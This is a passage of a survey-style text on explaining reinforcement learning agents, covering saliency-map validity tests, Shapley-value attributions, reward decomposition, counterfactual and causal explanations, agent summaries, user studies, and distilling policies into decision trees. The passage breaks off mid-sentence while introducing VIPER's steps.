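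Atrey and colleagues' first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it and breaks many bricks quickly. Saliency maps tend to highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. When they shifted the whole wall sideways, however, the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern.

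This result is evidence against the idea that the agent generally aims at tunnels. The map of the original frame could still be accurate, because the network may respond to a tunnel in one part of the wall and not in another. In that case, the mistake would be to infer that the agent has a concept of a tunnel because those pixels affect its output.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, so perhaps the agent used the score to track its position in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because it died early. Yet the score's salience over time stayed close to its pattern in an unaltered game. For maps made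 by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience was only 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, since altering it did harm, but gave almost no indication of when the agent would do badly.

The last hypothesis was that the agent pays more attention to enemies as they approach. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its salience. Maps made by blurring showed a weak relationship in the expected direction, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else that varies during play, such as the enemy's place on the board, could have produced the original pattern.

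Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but can't by themselves explain it. The survey shows that researchers had rarely checked their explanations, but it doesn't measure how many were false. The experiments cover three hypotheses and two games, with one agent per game. The team chose hypotheses about behaviour that looked atypical, interesting or popular.

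### Testing the maps themselves

A map could also fail at the more basic task of marking the pixels that affect the network. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested five methods on deep Q-networks trained to play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game.

Huber and colleagues first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then change drastically. Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the decision. The maps became much more sensitive to the output layer when Huber and colleagues altered the method to measure only the chosen action, which supports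 the criticism behind SARFA.

The other test began with a fully obscured screen. The researchers uncovered 84 pixels at a time, from most to least important according to the map, and recorded how quickly the network's output for its original action recovered. They measured both the Q-value and the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives. A good map should restore the output faster than a map of random scores.

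No method did well in every test. When black pixels obscured the screen, SARFA was best at finding pixels that affect the advantage in three of the four games. When random noise obscured it instead, random maps beat every method on this measure in Frostbite and Space Invaders. In Pac-Man, a method that covers patches with black squares scored 3.08 for the Q-value when the test also used black, against 0.53 for random maps. When the test used noise, the method scored 0.54 and random maps scored 0.85. Using grey squares instead of black raised the method's score in the noise test but lowered its score in the black test to about that of random maps. A map therefore shows what the network is sensitive to under one way of obscuring the screen, and the ranking of methods depends on which way the tester picks.

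Other researchers have compared agents' saliency maps with human eye movements. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses saliency maps to follow agents through training, describes earlier work in which Atari agents' maps became more similar to human gaze as the agents improved. Such comparisons test what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. An agent's map could match human gaze even if the agent used the information differently than people do.

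A better test would use a system whose workings are already known. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) recreated the Atari console in a form that gradient-based explanation methods can analyse. Their version exactly matches a standard emulator, in memory and on screen, for all 64 games they tried. A researcher could use an explanation method to identify which byte of memory produced a given pixel, then check the result against the console's design. So far they have demonstrated this only for the path from the joystick to the screen. Because this test uses the console rather than a trained agent, a method that passed would still need testing on networks.

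### Sharing credit among features

Altering one feature at a time gives misleading scores when features overlap. If either of two readings is enough to choose the right dose, hiding just one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, and here the features are the players.

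Let $F$ be the set of $n$ features and $v(C)$ the result when only the features in group $C$ are visible. The credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\,v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\,\big]$$

The bracketed term is the amount that feature $i$ adds to a group $C$ that lacks it. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the features. The credit for $i$ is therefore the average amount it adds across all orderings.

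Suppose an insulin agent has two features, the current glucose reading and recent exercise. From some state, its expected return is 0 with neither feature, 6 with only glucose, 2 with only exercise and 10 with both. The features can be added in two possible orders.

| Order revealed | Added by glucose | Added by exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose, then exercise | 6 − 0 = 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Exercise, then glucose | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
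| Average | 7 | 3 |

The Shapley credits of 7 and 3 add up to the full return of 10. Hiding one feature at a time from the complete state would give scores of 8 and 4, which add up to 12. The two features together are worth 2 more than the sum of what each achieves alone. Hiding features one at a time counts that bonus twice, while Shapley values split it equally between the features.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the result with every feature and the result with none. Two features that always add the same amount must get equal credit, and a feature that never adds anything must get none. If a result is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's credit must be the same weighted sum of its credits for those two. These conditions make the division of credit fair, but someone still has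 to choose which result to divide.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Early work with Shapley values in reinforcement learning often applied SHAP, a standard software package, to an agent's policy or value function. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) argues that researchers had not worked out what the resulting numbers meant, and presents its own framework, SVERL. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) extends SVERL to explain behaviour (the probability that the agent takes a given action), outcomes (the return the agent can expect to earn) and predictions (someone's estimate of that return).

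They illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction the sign reads "right, 10 miles", and the car turns right. At the second it reads "left, 2 miles", and the car turns left and arrives. Each turn costs one point and arriving earns ten, so the expected return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would have led to an equally short route, but a right turn at the second would have taken the car off the map.

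In this small world, either direction or distance alone is enough to tell the junctions apart, so the two features always receive the same credit.

| Target | Credit to each feature at the first junction | At the second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the sign, the car would turn at random. At the first junction, this would change its behaviour but not its expected return, so the outcome credits are zero. At the second, it would go off the map half the time, and its expected return would fall from 9 to 4. The two features share credit for the difference of 5. An observer who could not see the sign would estimate a return of 8.5, the average over the two junctions. Seeing the first sign would lower that estimate to 8, and seeing the second would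 raise it to 9.

Shapley values of a value function explain its predictions, not the agent's performance. The value function estimates the return of a policy that sees every feature, so hiding a feature from the value function makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the agent's actions. In a four-square gridworld from the 2023 paper, the best action is always to move north, with a return of 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. On a lower square, the vertical coordinate has a Shapley value of −0.5, because knowing it lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8. But an agent that couldn't see the coordinate would still go north and get a return of 8, so the coordinate contributes nothing to its performance.

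Crediting inputs for the estimated return can also miss inputs that matter. An agent playing noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the estimated return is zero in every position and no square gets any credit. But when the opponent has two in a row, the agent will lose unless it sees those two squares and blocks. Outcome credits correctly go mainly to those squares.

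### What the agent does without a feature

A trained policy needs a complete input, so every attribution method has to decide what "hidden" means. Greydanus and colleagues blur the feature, and Puri and colleagues take the piece off the board. SVERL mainly averages over the states that the agent might be in, given the features still visible. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when only the features in $C$ are visible is

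$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

where the average weights states by how often the agent visits them. Among all policies restricted to the visible features, this one stays closest to the original on average, as measured by squared error. For outcomes, Beechey and colleagues assume that the agent acts in this way whenever it is in the state they want to explain and sees everything elsewhere, so that any loss of return comes from features hidden in that state.

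SHAP instead fills in hidden features with values drawn at random from other states, ignoring how features go together. This can change which features get credit. Suppose the car's program uses only the direction on the sign, not the distance. Averaging over states the car might be in gives direction and distance 0.25 each for the turn at the first junction, because a distance of 10 miles reveals which junction it is and therefore which way the car will turn. Filling in values at random gives direction 0.5 and distance 0, which matches what the program uses, but it requires testing the program on a sign that reads "left, 10 miles", which never occurs. A neural network's response to an impossible input can be arbitrary, which is also why blurred game screens are suspect.

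Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over realistic states, and argue that most networks use every feature to some degree anyway. The drawback is that a feature's credit may reflect the information it carries rather than what the policy computes from it. The credit also depends on the state distribution, so two policies that respond identically at one junction can receive different explanations there because they act differently elsewhere in the city or visit states at different rates.

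### The cost of considering every group

Each feature can be visible or hidden, so $n$ features form $2^n$ groups. A 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper, with one feature per square, has 65,536 groups. Each group also requires an average over the game's states, which number about 175,000. Beechey and colleagues describe this game as near the limit of exact calculation. Treating each pixel of an 80-by-80 frame as a feature would give $2^{6400}$ groups, a number with more than 1,900 digits. Explaining outcomes is harder still, because every combination of a state and a group defines a slightly different policy, and each policy's return has to be estimated.

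*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate these quantities. One network receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. It can't distinguish states that look the same after masking, so its best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the value used in SVERL. Another network learns the credits. Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem, so this network is trained to make the credits of the features in each group add up as closely as possible to the change that the group produces. For outcomes, a further network estimates the return under each combination of hidden features.

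Beechey and Şimşek checked the results against exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour estimates, the outcome estimates and the outcome credits. At an error of 0.01, a typical estimate would be off by about 0.1, in a game where the player loses one point for each wrong guess. Estimates built on other estimates were less accurate than those built on exact values. For behaviour, the researchers found they could replace the first network with a single randomly sampled state, which halved the training time and removed that source of error.

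Beechey and Şimşek also ran FastSVERL on larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 features and, in the largest, at least 280 billion states. Training levelled off after about a million steps, and this number hardly grew with the size of the game. But nobody can compute exact credits for games this large, so the results can't be checked against them. The low final loss shows only that the second network fits the output of the first, which is itself an approximation. In one sample position the credits made sense, since recent guesses that narrowed down the code got high credit and an early, redundant guess got almost none. They have not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

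### What credit doesn't explain

Even exact credits don't show how a feature affects the result. Suppose the insulin agent's return had been 7 with glucose alone and 3 with exercise alone, and still 10 with both. The credits would again be 7 and 3, although the features would now contribute independently instead of reinforcing each other. A doctor also can't tell from glucose's credit of 7 whether a higher reading would have led to a larger dose, or whether the agent was using the reading as a sign that the patient had just eaten.

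Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values reveal neither causal mechanisms nor an agent's internal reasoning, and that people tend to read both into them. In Minesweeper, squares hiding a mine got negative outcome credit. One explanation is that seeing such a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. To check, the researchers had to calculate a separate set of credits for the probability of opening each square, and the results were consistent with this explanation. They also report that in the 2023 paper they accidentally swapped the credits for the horizontal and vertical coordinates in a taxi game and published an interpretation of the swapped numbers. The interpretation had seemed reasonable because they had considered only some of the combinations that go into each average.

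Saliency maps and Shapley values can credit only features of the input. In Gajcin and Dusparic's gridworld, both might mark the ice as important, but neither can credit the rewards that led the agent to cross it, because the size of the penalty isn't one of those features.

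## Explaining an action by its consequences

Other methods explain an action by comparing its likely consequences with those of the alternatives, rather than by scoring the features of the input. Besides the network and one observation, they need someone to divide the reward into types, provide a simulator or draw a causal graph, depending on the method.

### Splitting the Q-value by type of reward

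Suppose the agent in a self-driving car has a Q-value of 1 for braking and −1 for continuing. It brakes because 1 is higher, but the two numbers don't show what it gains by braking. Reward decomposition gives the agent a separate Q-value for each type of reward. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, write the reward and the Q-value as sums over the types $c$:

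$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

If the car's two types of reward are progress and collisions, its Q-values might break down like this:

| | Progress | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Continue | 5 | −6 | −1 |
| Brake minus continue | −3 | +5 | +2 |

Braking gives up 3 points of progress but avoids 5 points of expected collision penalties, so it scores 2 points higher than continuing. The table also shows how much the decision depends on the designer's choice of penalty. If collision penalties were half as large and the car drove the same way afterwards, braking would score 1.5 and continuing 2, so the car would continue.

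The parts add up only if they all describe the same future. If each part used Q-learning separately, the progress part could assume that the car drives on while the collision part assumed that it stops, and no single policy could achieve the sum. Anderson and colleagues used SARSA, an algorithm that updates every part using the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a') - Q_c(s,a)\,\big]$$

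An agent built this way adds up the parts and takes the action with the highest total, so the parts faithfully describe that last step. They don't show which features of the road produced the −6, so Anderson and colleagues made a saliency map for each part. The developer also has to plan for decomposition before training, and the reward has to split into types that mean something to the reader, which isn't possible if the agent only earns a single point for winning a game.

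Q-values can accurately show what an agent's choice was based on and still be a poor guide to what will happen. Anderson and colleagues' agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of several objects, some of them friendly. After training, it appeared never to attack a friendly object unless it had no other option. Yet it often expected large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy. The researchers traced this "paranoia" to SARSA. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random to explore, and some of those random attacks hit friends. The Q-values included the expected penalties for these future accidents and stayed the same when exploration stopped, so they overstated the danger.

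In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) keep the agent's Q-values whole and train a separate model for each source of reward. Each model learns how strongly its source, such as a flight of stairs, influences each state and action. This works with any learning algorithm, as long as the researchers can record the agent's experience during training. But the models' estimates don't add up to the agent's Q-value, because each is calculated as if the agent's later actions head for that model's source. For example, the model for the stairs gives a high value to states next to them even if the agent would never go down.

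Some agents pursue several goals, such as speed and low energy use in a running robot, and the user sets how much each goal matters. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) cuts such an agent's recorded behaviour into segments of 20 steps, groups similar segments, and trains new policies with one group left out each time. If leaving out long leaps lowers the robot's speed but saves energy, the leaps probably help it trade energy for speed. This attributes the trade-off to a pattern of movement instead of a single action. However, the new policies are smaller and trained to imitate the original, so the explanation may not hold for the original.

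### Playing out the alternative

With a simulator, an analyst can show the consequences of an action directly. COViz, the method in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), shows what happens after the agent's chosen action next to what would have happened after a different one. Alabdulkarim and colleagues add a comparison in words. In their example, a robot takes the lower route around a wall, and the user asks why it didn't take the upper route, which looks shorter. The method simulates both routes, compares the average influence of each source of reward along them, and reports that the upper route passes close to the stairs. The user could act on this explanation by blocking off the stairs, but couldn't act on "going down has a higher Q-value", although that answer would also be correct.

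The simulated alternative may not be the one the user has in mind. COViz forces one different action and then lets the agent continue as usual. The researchers first tried this in states where the agents' Q-values differed most between actions. After the forced action, the agents tended to return to their original path, so the two videos were almost identical. Alabdulkarim and colleagues let the user specify a sequence of actions, which better fits questions such as "why didn't you take the other road?"

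Chance also makes consequences harder to explain. In the gridworld with a penalty of 50, the agent takes the 14-step detour because it loses 15 points on average when it crosses two squares of ice. But in about 90% ($0.95^2$) of simulated crossings it has no accident and loses only 10 points. A user who watched one of these would conclude that the detour was a mistake. The simulator therefore has to run each alternative many times, and the explanation has to include the rare bad outcomes.

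### Chains of cause and effect

People often explain an action through a chain of effects, such as building a barracks to train soldiers who can then attack. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) generate such explanations with an action influence model, a graph of the environment's variables in which each arrow is labelled with the action that makes one variable affect another. In their simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, arrows run from supply depots and barracks to the number of allied units, and they apply only when the agent trains marines. The chains end in the variables that earn reward, the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

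A person has to draw the arrows. During training, a regression model learns the size of each effect from the agent's experience. To answer a "why" question, the method follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and reports the first and last links. To answer a "why not" question, it also estimates the state in which the other action would have been the right choice, and reports what differs. In one example, the agent has one supply depot and builds another, and the user asks why it didn't build a barracks. The model calculates that a barracks would be the right choice if the agent had three depots. It therefore answers that the agent builds a depot to have more depots, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

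Madumal and colleagues tested whether such models could predict the agent's next action. With linear regression, accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft, which had only four actions and nine variables, 69.7% in MountainCar, and 56.9% for a simulated two-legged walker. The model doesn't handle the walker's continuous actions well. An explanation is hard to rely on if the model behind it often predicts the wrong action.

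Even an accurate model describes how actions change the environment rather than how the network chooses an action. For example, only one of Déletang and colleagues' two key-collecting agents took the state of the door into account, but a graph in which the key opens the door and the door leads to the reward would explain both agents in the same way.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* lists the hand-drawn graph as a weakness, and later methods learn the arrows from data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) does this and can handle continuous actions, but someone still has to supply the variables. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object that tying arrows to actions produces obvious explanations in games with many units, such as that attacking units damage the enemy's base. Their graphs instead relate strategic quantities,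 such as how many units of each type a player has. Experts choose these quantities, and the method assumes that the chosen set includes everything that affects both a cause and its outcome. If something is left out, the graph may show an arrow where there is only a correlation.

An action can also matter mainly because it makes a later action possible. In a study for *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people wrote 240 explanations of what StarCraft agents were doing, and most often mentioned a future action that depended on the present one. The paper therefore adds the later action to the causal explanation, as in "the agent trains marines so that it can attack." A recurrent neural network predicts the later action, and a small decision tree trained to imitate the agent gives the conditions for the present one. Because the tree learns from the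 agent's choices, it predicts them better than the causal model alone, with 88.7% accuracy in MountainCar and 68.0% for the walker.

### Situations in which the agent would act differently

The methods so far keep the situation fixed and change the action. A counterfactual explanation in supervised learning instead gives the smallest change to the input that would change the output. A bank's customer might learn that a slightly higher income would have got them the loan. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this definition doesn't carry over to agents, because two states with nearly the same features can be many actions apart. In the gridworld, swapping the blue key for a red one changes only one feature of the state, but might take the agent a dozen steps.

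*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) provides a software library that includes the RACCER method, which measures distance in actions instead of features. RACCER searches for a state in which the agent would act differently. It favors states that can be reached in few actions, through actions the policy would probably take, and with little dependence on luck. One version searches forward from the present to show what could lead to a different decision later. Another goes back several steps and changes what the agent did, which might show, for example, that the agent would now be moving left if it had picked up the red key.

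Gajcin and colleagues tested the methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated sharing scheme. They compared them with a neural network trained on recorded states to generate counterfactuals directly. Only 82% of the network's counterfactuals obeyed basic rules, such as that no station holds more bikes than it has room for. All of RACCER's did, because it takes its states from the simulator. But RACCER took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation, depending on the version, while the network took less than a millisecond after more than half a day of training. RACCER also needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, a feature the researchers had to add to theirs. These measurements concern the quality of the examples, not whether they help people understand the agent.

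### Choosing which episodes to watch

Someone who wants to know how an agent behaves in general could simply watch it, but most of what they saw would be routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select short clips around the states where the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as the difference between its largest and smallest Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

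If braking and continuing are the only options, the state in the driving example has an importance of 1 − (−1) = 2. The 2021 paper *I Don't Think So* gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where carrying on would mean a long detour. As the agent runs in simulation, HIGHLIGHTS keeps a fixed number of states, replacing the least important one whenever it finds a more important state. Each clip also includes the steps just before and after the state. This can produce many clips of nearly the same situation, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

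People in Amir and Amir's study rated these summaries as more helpful than baseline summaries and judged agents' abilities more accurately from them. The diverse version improved their judgements further. The agents played Pac-Man and had trained for different lengths of time, so participants had to tell better players from worse ones, which is easier than working out why an agent plays as it does.

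The formula depends on the worst available action, even an absurd one. If the car could also swerve into a barrier, with a Q-value of −50, the importance of the same moment would rise from 2 to 51, even though the choice between braking and continuing would not change. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a related problem in a small version of Pac-Man. In many of the most important states, Pac-Man was right next to the food, so his decision to eat it needed no explanation.

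The formula also relies on the agent's own estimates. An agent that hasn't learned that a junction is dangerous may have similar Q-values for every action there, so the junction won't appear in the summary. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the selected clips tend to show an agent's best performance, and proposes further criteria to show its limitations.

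Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let the user decide what to look for. The user fills in drop-down menus that describe the start of a clip, its end and what happens in between. Suppose someone wants to see a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car, gets clear of it at some point and finishes in lane 4. ASQ-IT turns such requests into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. With $F$ for "at some point" and "last" for the final frame, this request could be written as

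$$\text{lane}_1 \wedge \text{behind} \wedge F(\neg\,\text{behind}) \wedge F(\text{last} \wedge \text{lane}_4)$$

The program then searches a library of recorded clips for those that satisfy the formula. The menus for the driving task allow 30,000 different requests, and those for the game Frogger allow almost 11 billion. Amitai and colleagues noticed that their Frogger agent sometimes moved backwards for no apparent reason. A user can ask for clips in which the agent moves backwards while the road ahead is clear, and then refine the request.

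ASQ-IT needs only recordings of the agent, not its Q-values or network, although an expert has to choose the properties that users can ask about. In a first study, people without technical training could understand and write requests. In a second, people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faults in agents with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary. They also formed hypotheses about the agent's behaviour, tested them and rejected some. But a clip that shows the agent moving backwards doesn't explain why it did so, and an empty search result shows only that the recordings contain no matching case.

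### What people learn from explanations

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) criticise studies that rely on ratings of satisfaction, confidence or understanding. They recommend measuring whether people can use the explanation, for example to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal or complete a task. The right test depends on the audience, since an explanation that helps a developer find a fault may not help an intensive-care doctor decide when to trust an agent. Each test also has weaknesses. People can sometimes guess the next action without an explanation, so Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets none. Predicting one action correctly is also little evidence that someone understands a plan that takes hundreds.

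Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people equally among four conditions: video of the StarCraft agent with no explanation, video with a note of which variable an action was likely to increase, video with standard causal explanations, and video with more detailed causal explanations. After five clips, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new ones. They received two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know", so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16. The average was 8.53 with video alone, 8.97 with the notes and 10.90 with the standard causal explanations. The more detailed causal explanations averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than video alone.

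Participants rated the standard causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the notes, but their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly. The explanations also did not significantly increase trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that more interaction may be necessary, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* repeated the prediction test with 90 people and three scenarios. These are the shares of correct answers:

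| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Causal plus later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the enemy's base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Causal explanations alone brought a significant improvement only in the first scenario. Explanations that also included the later action worked better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but better than causal explanations alone only in the third. In that scenario, participants chose their own next action in a series of building steps. Explanations that describe what each step makes possible may have taught them more about how the game works than about how the agent decides.

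Anderson and colleagues showed 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, either reward bars (a chart of the decomposed Q-values), saliency maps, both, or neither. Participants predicted each of an agent's 14 attacks before seeing what it did and any explanation for it, and at the end described how the agent made decisions. People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. The bars seem to have contributed more to this than the maps, whose separate effect was not significant. All eight participants who noticed the agent's "paranoia" had seen the bars, which suggests that reward decomposition can help people find errors in an agent's estimates. The maps helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die; 10 of the 15 who noticed this had seen them.

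The better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between attacks and did not improve with practice. Where the agent's choice was counterintuitive, every group could do worse than random guessing. On three of the 14 attacks, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. In one of these, the agent attacked the weakest enemy, which participants without explanations could guess from a simple rule, while some of those with both tried to take everything they saw into account. The group with both explanations also took longer than the separate effects of the bars and maps would predict, and ran out of time on 17 occasions, against 10 for the other three groups combined.

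The combination worked better in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), where people saw reward bars alongside clips contrasting the agent's behaviour with an alternative. They understood the agent's preferences significantly better with both than with either alone. Alabdulkarim and colleagues found that people predicted an agent better with their explanations than with other standard types, and rated them as more understandable and satisfying. Prediction and satisfaction can therefore improve together, but researchers have to measure both to know whether they did.

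Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four Ms Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and picked the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

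| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants rated the video and the next action almost equally easy to understand, although the video was nearly twice as effective. They found the expected rewards hardest to understand, yet were second most accurate with them. Much of that success came from the agent trying to lose a life, the only goal with negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since participants who were very confident about an answer based on the next action were right only 21% of the time.

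Every group in the study received an explanation, but stating the next action in words comes close to giving none, and Gyevnar and Towers suggest using it as a baseline. SARFA explains single actions, but participants were asked about goals, so the low score for its saliency maps doesn't show that it marks the wrong pixels. With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for every goal, which suggests that participants took the highlighted objects to be the agent's goal.

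Watching an agent is also a limited way to learn its policy. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, showed 39 people demonstrations of two simulated robots and tested whether they could predict the robots' behaviour in new situations. Some participants also explained their predictions, and others corrected examples of wrong behaviour. Both techniques help students in classrooms, but neither significantly improved predictions, immediately or a day later. With only 12 to 14 people per group, however, the study could detect only a large effect. The choice of robot made more difference. Participants predicted the behaviour of a delivery taxi much better than that of a robot that could choose to ride a skateboard, a task in which penalties and rewards were more closely balanced.

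## Copying a neural policy into a decision tree

Someone could read a simpler policy that imitates an agent, often a decision tree, instead of watching the agent itself. Each internal node compares one feature of the state with a threshold and sends the state down one of two branches, and each leaf gives an action. Qian and colleagues trace an example from LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. The first node checks whether the vertical velocity is −0.05 or less, where negative numbers mean falling. The craft's velocity is −0.58, so it takes the left branch. The next node checks how fast the craft is rotating, another checks the vertical velocity again, and the path ends at a leaf that fires the main engine. Anyone can follow this path and explain that the engine fires to slow the craft because it is falling fast.

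The published diagram shows only the top three levels, but the scores Qian and colleagues report are for the full tree. A tree has one more leaf than tests, so a tree with 31 nodes has 15 tests and 16 leaves. Many of the trees below are much larger.

Trees are hard to train by trial and error. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an existing method on cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves to keep a pole balanced on it. After 200,000 practice runs, the tree scored 104.3 out of 200. By copying a neural network, they got a tree with a single test that scored 200, so even a very small tree can represent a good policy that trial and error failed to find. Distillation avoids this difficulty by using a trained network as the teacher.

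### From behaviour cloning to VIPER

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of distillation. The developer runs the network, records each state and the action taken there, and fits a tree to the records as if they were labelled examples in supervised learning. With $\pi$ for the network, $\hat\pi$ for the copy and $\ell$ for a loss that penalises disagreement, the aim is

$$\min_{\hat\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\big[\ell(s,\hat\pi)\big]$$

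The average covers the states that the network visits. After a mistake, the tree may reach states that the records don't include, and its errors can accumulate.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as a remedy. The first round is behaviour cloning. The developer then runs the copy and records the action the network would have chosen in each state the copy reached. The developer adds these examples to the earlier ones and trains the next copy on all of them. If a copy of the gridworld agent keeps entering a corner that the original never visits, the next round's data will include that corner and the moves the network would make to leave it. After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the copy that does best in validation.

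DAgger needs a teacher that can choose an action in any state. A neural network can do this with little computation, but hospital records don't contain the dose a physician would have given in a situation that never arose. The developer also has to let half-trained copies act, which is harmless in a simulator but dangerous when the copy is treating a patient.

With enough rounds, DAgger produces a copy whose expected cost satisfies

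$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

This bound has the same form as the earlier linear one, but it replaces the copy's error rate with $\epsilon_N$, the lowest average loss that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve over the states from all $N$ rounds. As before, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance. If no small tree fits those states well, $\epsilon_N$ stays large however many rounds the developer runs. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

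DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although some are harmless and others end the episode. A network trained with Q-learning contains estimates of the difference. If the copy chooses $\hat\pi(s)$ once and the network handles the rest, the loss in return is $V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,\hat\pi(s))$. VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues introduced, weights each state by the largest value this loss could take:

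$$w(s) = V^\pi(s) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Suppose the network's Q-values for three actions are 10, 9.9 and 9.7 on open floor and 10, 9 and 4 beside the ice, and that it takes the best action in both places. The weights are then 0.3 on open floor and 6 beside the ice, so the state beside the ice counts 20 times as much. For a network that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the weight is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips.

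VIPER repeats these steps for $N$ rounds:

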